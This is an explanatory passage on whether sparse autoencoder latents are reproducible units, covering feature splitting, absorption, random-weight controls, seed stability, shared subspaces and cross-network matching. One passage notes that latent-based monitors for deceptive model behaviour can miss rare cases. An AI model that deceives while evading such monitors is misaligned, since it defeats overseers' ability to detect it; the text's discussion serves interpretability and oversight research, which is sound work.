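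A toy version with only letters and digits shows why a larger dictionary would split the latent. Suppose the network produces (1, 0.4) on letters in base64 and (1, −0.4) on digits. In a small dictionary with room for one base64 latent, that latent has the direction (1, 0) and reconstructs both as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.16. With λ = 0.1, the penalty on activity adds 0.1, for a total of 0.26. A larger dictionary can have one latent along (1, 0.4) and one along (1, −0.4), each scaled to length one. The encoder can separate letters from digits by the sign of the second entry. Only one latent is active at a time, with a coefficient of 1.08, so the error is zero and the total is about 0.11.

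Each new direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the old one, and the two have a cosine of 0.72 with each other. Has the team found one feature or two? The network's activations are the same in both cases and contain both what letters and digits share and how they differ.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces stitching, a test of whether a larger dictionary only divides up what a smaller one already had. The test adds a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap. In the toy example, adding the letters latent to the small dictionary counts base64 twice, so the reconstruction of (1, 0.4) becomes (2, 0.4) and the squared error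 rises from 0.16 to 1. Replacing the old latent with both new ones brings the error to zero.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask's team used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Comparing dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, they found 657 new latents in the larger one. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some information, not just representing the same information more coarsely.

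Some latents in the larger dictionary closely matched several latents in the smaller one, as if they combined them. To break down such latents, Leask's team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, treating each direction as a data point. The second dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein was rebuilt as a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many entries in the second dictionary resembled latents in small dictionaries trained directly on the network.

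Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields a list of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Stitching gives good evidence that the smaller dictionaries they tested were incomplete. The evidence against indivisibility is weaker. The second dictionary explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent could have a component of its own besides the shared ones. The analysis also covers only directions, so it doesn't establish whether later layers treat Einstein as a unit. Leask and colleagues tested two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether a privileged list exists.

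### Latents with holes

Split latents are usually still easy to recognise. In a dictionary of Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To test whether two latents are pieces of one feature, they check how much better the pair classifies tokens than the best single latent does. They measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the selected tokens that really start with the letter, and recall $R$, the share of tokens starting with the letter that the classifier selects:

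$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 tokens starting with L are lowercase. A latent that fires on exactly those 90 detects tokens starting with L with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 score of 0.95. Adding a latent that fires on exactly the uppercase ones raises the F1 score to 1. Chanin's team counted any gain above 0.03 as a split.

Chanin's team also found a kind of failure that is much harder to notice. Latent 6510 of a layer-3 dictionary seems to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short". Latent 1085 is active on "short" instead, and its direction points slightly towards "starts with S". The team measured this with a linear probe, a classifier they trained on the network's activations for tokens with known first letters. Latent 1085's cosine with the probe's direction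 was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as latent 6510's typically is on words starting with S. Latent 1085 therefore contributes about as much of "starts with S" on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on other such words.

An ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. The experimenters asked the model for a word's first letter and measured its raw score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other 25. For "short", ablating latent 1085 reduced this difference far more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect. This is called feature absorption because the specific latent had absorbed part of the general one.

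This happens because of the penalty on activity. "Short" always starts with S, so using one combined latent adds less to the penalty than using two separate ones, as with "red circle". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that the second feature appeared only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped activating whenever the second was present.

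Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Two dictionaries of the same layer can therefore both have a "starts with S" latent, but only one of the latents may activate on "short". If two features are the same only when they activate on exactly the same inputs, these are different features. But the gap is in the dictionary, because the probe still detects "starts with S" in the network's activations on "short", and the model still uses it.

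### Controls with random parts

A latent can also have a good label even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

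They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each one. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

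The overlap in scores between trained and randomised models depends on model size. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken's team had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A likely reason for the overlap is that a randomised network still turns the same word into the same vector, unless the input is scrambled as in the control. A latent that is active only on the word "coffee" is therefore easy to label in any such network. Heap's team measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. It was concentrated on one or a few tokens in randomised networks, but became more spread out in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers respond to more abstract properties.

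Such a label can be accurate. The randomised network has a direction that responds to "coffee", but that direction comes from the network's input and architecture. A high label score therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the network computes anything with it. Heap and colleagues compared averages, so their result doesn't imply that any particular latent of a trained model is trivial, and they don't claim it does. But it does mean the coffee team should also score labels on a randomised copy of model A, rather than treat 0.5 as the only baseline.

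Korznikov's team ran the opposite control in 2026, with a trained network and partly random dictionaries. They used Gemma 2 2B and fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move as long as their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. For one type of dictionary, labels in the milder version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training.

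The mild version also did as well as the ordinary dictionary, or better, in a causal test. The experimenters replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model would output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language. With fully random directions, the score fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62.

The mild version is only partly random, though, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6. That is large in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random versions did worse at both reconstruction and editing. The experiment is good evidence that the usual scores are too lenient, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues present it, but weaker evidence that the learned directions don't matter.

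Their artificial data support the complaint about scores more directly. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of the four dictionary types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

### When one network is enough

Someone who wants to monitor or edit model A could reply that much of this doesn't matter, because the tool only has to work on A. They can store the dictionary alongside A's weights, and the stored latents work no worse if another training run would have produced different ones. The uses Bricken and colleagues list for a good decomposition also need only one network. They include measuring what a feature contributes to one output, watching for its activation and changing behaviour predictably.

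The reply is sound, though limited. It also implies that splitting is fairly harmless, because a base64 monitor can read all three latents and raise an alarm if any is active. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

But a label score is poor evidence that the monitor works well. Half the passages in Korznikov's test are already known to activate the latent, and the other half are random, so the test rarely includes a word like "short", on which the latent should be active but isn't. To find such misses, the team has to collect examples of the property without looking at the latent's activity. In the first-letter task, no dictionary's latents matched the linear probe, so a team with enough labelled examples may do better with a probe. Chanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about monitors for deceptive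 behaviour, where a few missed cases could matter more than good average performance.

An edit also needs a test for side effects. Ronge's team reduced a latent in Llama 3.1 labelled as references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, and the model then wrote less about protection when it gave advice on chemical experiments. The edit also made the model avoid the word "exposure" when it wrote about photography. An engineer can discover this side effect by trying the edit on enough prompts, whether or not any other model has such a latent.

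## Checking whether a feature returns when the dictionary is retrained

The coffee team has three dictionaries for model A, each with a latent labelled "coffee". If the three latents describe one feature of A, they should share more than a label. The team can start by comparing the latents' directions, since all three dictionaries describe the same layer.

To isolate the effect of the dictionary's seed, each dictionary must train on the same activations, in the same order, from the same fixed network, so that only the dictionary's random starting weights differ. The team should also check that these weights do differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report learning from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, started from the same seed. Other researchers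 had matched latents between adjacent layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the shared seed.

### Pairing the latents

Shuffling a dictionary's latents leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so researchers have to pair the latents of two dictionaries before counting how many agree. The quick way is to take each latent's best match, the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, but several latents may then share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of the cosine similarities. The Hungarian algorithm finds these pairs without trying every arrangement.

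The two rules can disagree. Suppose one dictionary has latents for coffee and espresso, the other has latents for coffee and hot drinks, and the cosines between the two sets are as follows.

| | "Coffee" in dictionary 2 | "Hot drinks" in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" in dictionary 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "Espresso" in dictionary 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In a small example, dictionary 1 has latents for "coffee" and "espresso", and dictionary 2 has latents for "coffee" and "hot drinks". The "coffee" latent in dictionary 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to "coffee" and 0.6 to "hot drinks" in dictionary 2. For "espresso", the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2. The best-match rule therefore matches both latents of dictionary 1 to "coffee". The Hungarian algorithm uses each latent only once and maximizes total similarity, so it pairs "coffee" with "hot drinks" and "espresso" with "coffee", for a total of 1.4 instead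 of 1.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the best-match rule counts two matches and the one-to-one rule counts one.

Such conflicts are rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched latents. The best-match rule also needs much less computation. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, and EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, needed 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

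Most studies use a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold. EleutherAI chose it because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose partner differed between matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other. But chance can't explain such a match, because in a layer with 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

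### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. An earlier post from EleutherAI gives 53% for what appears to be the same setup, so the exact figure is uncertain. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

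Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one dictionary. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that each new run would still produce some latents that the other runs lack.

Many of these unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was labelled as responding to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other dictionary could have missed the citation latent.

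Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Their results are strong evidence that one dictionary isn't a complete list, but weaker evidence that no such list exists, because two dictionaries could each contain a different part of a longer list.

Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a rate. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 1 billion tokens of text. These were TopK dictionaries, which have no penalty on activity. They keep the *k* largest coefficients on each token, in this case 64, and set the rest to zero. The experimenters took one dictionary as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, using the best match by decoder direction. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

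$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

where $d_j^{(s)}$ is direction $j$ of dictionary $s$, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a coffee latent has a match in 93 of the 95 dictionaries, its rate is 93/95, or 0.98. Gerasimov's team called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95, which takes 91 matches, and unstable if its rate was at most 0.05, which allows four. A latent with 57 matches has a rate of 0.60 and belongs to neither group.

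A team with only three dictionaries can't make these distinctions, because it can look for each latent of the anchor dictionary in only two others. A latent with a true return rate of 0.7 will return in both 49% of the time.

On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is well above the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree, and used different networks and larger dictionaries.

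The type of dictionary makes a considerable difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the TopK type with four others on the same layer. The ordinary type penalizes activity. BatchTopK sets the budget of active latents for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several budgets, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

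| Dictionary type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary, with activity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
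| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ordinary dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst. Good reconstruction doesn't always require more instability, though. The JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active latents explains as much variance as the TopK dictionary with 80, but has about a third as many unstable latents. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, since Gerasimov and colleagues elsewhere report different figures, 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, for the same nominal TopK setting.

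The results also depend on the network and the layer. In TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents, 0.5% of latents were unstable in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 21.9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

Training the dictionary longer removes only part of the instability. Gerasimov's team varied the amount of training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then settled near 8%, while the stable share kept rising at a slowing rate.

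### What the unstable latents do

In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the label, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

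To measure how much each group matters, the experimenters masked stable and unstable latents separately, leaving them out of the reconstruction. They then substituted this reduced reconstruction for GPT-2's own activations and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They masked four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable group is less active. Even so, masking the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the predictions, while masking the stable latents harmed both much more.

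The allowance was generous, because the stable latents were only about 2.4 times as active as the unstable ones. The test shows that unstable latents contribute little on average over ordinary text, but this average is a poor measure of a latent that matters on a few unusual inputs.

Retraining also revealed a problem that label scores had not. Heap and colleagues had found that latents from randomised networks can get good labels. Gerasimov's team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and again some latents got high label scores. But hardly any latents in these dictionaries were stable across retraining, whereas the trained GPT-2 had a large stable group over a wide range of thresholds.

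### Two dictionaries for one plane

A latent that doesn't return might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. The toy dictionary for coffee, tennis and law had directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If another seed gave directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, each would be 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the first dictionary. The highest cosine similarity would be 0.5, so no latent would have a match at a threshold of 0.7.

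Yet both dictionaries can represent every point in the plane, because each point lies on or between two neighbouring directions of either dictionary and is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. The first dictionary represents the point (1, 0) with its 0-degree latent at strength 1. The second uses its 60-degree and 300-degree latents, each at strength 1, because (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0).

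Which dictionary training favours, if either, depends on where the network's activations fall. If they fall only along 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first dictionary uses one latent per token and the second uses two. For an activation of strength 1, the penalty is then λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the first. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, both dictionaries have the same average penalty, about 1.65λ with the best coefficients, and the random seed determines which one training finds. It then makes no sense to ask whether the network's real feature lies at 0 or at 60 degrees, although the network does have a two-dimensional structure there.

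Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-2. They took the directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary and fitted a subspace to them, which is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Then they measured how much of the unstable latents from another dictionary lay in that subspace:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i \|P d_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}$$

Here $P$ projects each direction $d_i$ onto the subspace. The share is 1 if all the directions lie inside the subspace, as in the plane example. In GPT-2, a subspace from one dictionary described the unstable latents of another nearly as well as those of the first. The subspace therefore stayed largely the same across seeds, even though the individual directions changed.

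Agreement between subspaces is much stronger evidence when the subspaces are small. GPT-2's layers have 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have, on average, 59% of its squared length in a fixed subspace of 451 dimensions but only 0.3% in a fixed plane. The unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, and the stable latents occupied about 80%. These figures use effective rank, which counts the dimensions that a set of directions uses to a substantial degree. Gerasimov's team compared subspaces of many sizes, and the result held for small ones too, but this doesn't show that the unstable latents divide into separate planes with a few latents each.

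Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show that a shared plane is enough to cause instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to one plane, with eight active at a time. TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries agreed on the subspace of those features much better than chance. The researchers add that other causes may also produce unstable latents in real models.

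### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The mathematics of this problem is older than its application to language models. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) asked when data generated by the rule $y = Aa$ are enough on their own to determine the matrix $A$. The columns of $A$ are $m$ directions, and the vector $a$ contains their coefficients, of which at most $k$ are nonzero.

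Their answer starts from the spark condition, which requires that different sparse coefficients always give different data:

$$A a_1 = A a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2 \qquad \text{whenever } a_1 \text{ and } a_2 \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

Hillar and Sommer proved that a dictionary of *m* directions is unique if no direction is a weighted sum of up to 2*k* − 1 others and the data are varied enough. Any other dictionary of *m* directions that reproduces all the data exactly, with at most *k* active at a time, is the original with its entries reordered and rescaled.

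The proof is short when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose the data include one example of each feature. Another dictionary must represent every example as a multiple of one of its own directions. Two examples can't be multiples of the same direction, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So each direction in the other dictionary is a multiple of a different original direction.

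In the plane example, the directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees meet the condition for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2, because the first two add up to the negative of the third. For the same reason, recovery of the 20 artificial features in one plane was not guaranteed when eight features could be active together.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Hillar and Sommer showed that *k* + 1 random examples of every possible combination of *k* features are enough to make the dictionary unique. With 16 features and three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 examples suffice. With 16,384 features and 64 active, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, far more than any text could contain. This amount is sufficient but not a minimum, so a real dictionary may be unique with much less data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

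Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, arguing that a TopK dictionary is designed to meet these conditions because it fixes the number of active latents and minimises reconstruction error. They tested this on data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. After one-to-one matching, the directions learned by TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for ordinary dictionaries.

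In TopK dictionaries trained on language model activations, where nobody knows the true directions, paired latents from different dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. This average doesn't give the share of latents that return. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

TopK dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones on Song's artificial data, but Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found the reverse on real networks. A plausible reason is that Song gave the TopK dictionary the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. Nobody knows either number for a language model. The theorem also requires a dictionary to reconstruct the activations exactly, and real dictionaries don't. In the GPT-2 comparison, the TopK dictionary with 64 active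 latents left almost 11% of the variance unexplained.

### Curves or atoms

Some researchers think structures like the evenly filled circle are common in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents properties that vary by degrees or in a cycle. They found that the days of the week lay on a loop, while ages, temperatures and colours lay on other curved shapes. They call such shapes manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which shows that the model uses these shapes.

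A dictionary could represent the weekday loop compactly, with a small group of latents that are all active for every day, or it could tile the loop, with different latents for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary and found a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping latents contributed to the representation. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

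If a loop has no natural starting point, the tiles can begin anywhere on it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why dictionaries differ between seeds. The explanation fits Gerasimov's shared subspaces well. But the link is still an inference, because Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments examined how dictionaries divide up known shapes, not how often latents return.

Peng and colleagues assume the opposite, that a definite list of atoms exists. They prove that if a network builds its activations from sufficiently varied combinations of at most *K* atoms, any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* latents at once. If dictionaries recover the most common atoms first, as the theory predicts, seed dependence should occur mainly among rare features, because the dictionary has room for only some of them. Gerasimov's unstable latents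 have low activity, which is consistent with this prediction.

Their tests on two embedding models varied more than the seed. In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the latents for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched when Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal size on different collections of text. These shares are substantial, given that new text is a bigger change than a new seed.

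The two accounts conflict over how a network arranges its features. Peng and colleagues assume in their proofs a stricter version of the spark condition, under which a plane can contain only a few atoms. A loop with a different atom for each point would violate this condition. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce a curved shape if their activations are correlated, and they found small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours.

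The evidence so far doesn't show which is right, partly because Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts while Bhalla and Gerasimov studied inner layers of language models. If atoms exist, instability should shrink as dictionaries grow, provided the number of active latents is right. When Gerasimov's dictionaries grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 8.0% to 5.1% in layer 7 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Peng and colleagues could answer that the Pythia dictionaries had the wrong number of active latents.

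### Whether the subspace should be the unit

When single latents don't return but the subspace they span does, the team could report the subspace as the feature. In the plane example, this would give the right count, because the two dictionaries together contain six latents but describe one structure in the network. Bhalla and colleagues also recommend interpreting latents in groups. A single latent from the weekday loop covers only part of it, and steering with that latent alone can push activations off the loop.

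However, a subspace leaves out a lot of information. Someone who knows only the weekday plane can't tell that the days form a loop in it or where Thursday lies on that loop, so a monitor for Thursday still has to pick out one region of the plane. A subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 is also of little use, since it would be nearly impossible to label, and ablating it would remove most of what the layer contains.

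Cosine similarity is a poor way to find the right group of latents, because latents for opposite sides of a loop point in quite different directions. Bhalla's team took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, and tested which measures would sort the nine back into their groups. Cosines between directions failed, while two measures of which latents are active together worked well. One of them, the Ising model from physics, estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for the influence of all the others. A negative link can also be a sign that two latents belong together. For example, latents for Monday and Friday may never be active on the same token.

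With this method, the team recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

If the coffee latent is stable, the coffee team can reasonably treat its direction as the unit. If it isn't, the team can look for the smallest group of latents whose subspace returns, and report the subspace's dimension and what share of the other dictionaries' directions falls inside it. If no small group returns either, the latent may still be useful, but the team has little evidence that it corresponds to a feature of A.

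### What more stability costs

Changing how a dictionary is trained can make individual latents more likely to return. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the dictionary's weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the share of latents that returned across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The steering success rate also rose, from 6.3% of trials to 13.0%.

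These shares count only live latents, and the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. The number of reproducible latents therefore grew from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), far less than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, which a team could also get by training a small one from the start, but they haven't tested this. Of the 300 surviving latents they sampled, 115 got no valid label.

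*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Directions in an ordinary dictionary can point anywhere. The restriction ties the dictionary to the data, so its directions depend less on the random seed. The method was developed for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

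Their remedy is to pool latents from several dictionaries. They drop any latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool, then keep the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average label score was higher (0.85 compared with 0.82), but it scored slightly lower on two tests of targeted edits (0.258 compared with 0.269, and 0.090 compared with 0.107).

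Pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, though a modest number of source dictionaries was enough. It also deliberately discards rare latents. During further training, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help with reconstruction and aren't merely random.

The least intrusive way to make latents more reproducible is to train on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on small samples and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents had a strict match in the large-data dictionary, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the large-data dictionary. A dictionary can therefore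 reconstruct well long before its latents become reproducible, so good reconstruction can't replace retraining as a check on whether features return.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that enough data will make the directions agree, but only if all the best solutions contain the same features and training finds one of those solutions. The evenly filled circle fails the first condition, so more text would not make its directions agree. The plateau near 8% in GPT-2 is consistent with some features being of this kind, but it could also mean that training gets stuck in poor solutions.

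### Stable latents that the method creates

Song and colleagues want the field to make consistency between runs a standard criterion for judging dictionaries. They argue on practical grounds that labelling latents takes a lot of work, which researchers have to repeat for every new dictionary unless the latents return. Other researchers also can't replicate a claim about a latent if their own dictionary lacks that latent. These are good reasons to report reappearance rates, and measuring them takes only some extra training runs.

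Consistency across retraining is a weak reason to choose a method. Principal component analysis, an older technique that finds perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data. But when Peng and colleagues applied it to different collections of text, at most 15% of the directions matched, with a median of 1%. The directions reflected the particular text more than the model, even though they were reproducible on the same data.

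Sparse autoencoders have biases that also survive a change of seed. Whatever the starting weights, the activity penalty favours combined latents such as "red circle", and absorption can leave the same gap at "short" in one dictionary after another. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-entry dictionary that combines the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. They see it as a mixture of several atoms that a small dictionary merges to save room. The same pressure would act on every seed, so such a mixture could be highly stable.

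The control with random weights excludes artefacts that come from the input and the architecture alone, but not these mixtures, which arise from real correlations in a trained network's activations. To detect the mixtures, the team has to change something other than the seed, such as the training text, the type of dictionary or its size.

If the coffee latents from all three dictionaries match at 0.7, the team has good evidence that this way of training keeps finding roughly the same direction in model A. If the direction also turns up in a JumpReLU dictionary trained on other text, it is much harder to dismiss as a product of the method. The team would still have to check that ablating each latent changes A's output in the same way.

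## Matching features between separately trained networks

Suppose the coffee team finds a stable coffee latent in both models. To claim that A and B share a coffee feature, the team has to compare the two latents. Cosine similarity worked within one layer of A, but it doesn't help here because each network has its own coordinates. Even two networks that differ only in their random seed can represent the same feature in unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, so the team should expect a value like that whether or not the networks share the feature.

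Neurons are a partial exception. When a network applies a nonlinear function to each entry of its activation vector separately, rotating the activations would change what the network computes, so the entries are natural units to compare. But their order is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in A may correspond to neuron 402 in B.

Researchers deal with the problem in three ways. Some compare when the two latents are active, which doesn't involve directions. Others fit a map from one activation space to the other and then compare directions, or avoid the problem by training one dictionary on both networks at once.

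### Correlating activity on the same text

To compare activity, the team runs the same text through both networks and records how active each latent is on every token. With five tokens, the record might look like this.

| Token | "Coffee" in A | "Coffee" in B | "Tennis" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| espresso | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| latte | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| racket | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

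The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two latents' activations on token $t$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

For the two coffee latents this gives 13/√(8 × 22), or 0.98. For A's coffee latent and B's tennis latent it gives −5/√(8 × 20), or −0.40. The team would therefore pair the two coffee latents. B's coffee latent is more active overall, and the two networks may have different numbers of dimensions, but neither difference affects the match.

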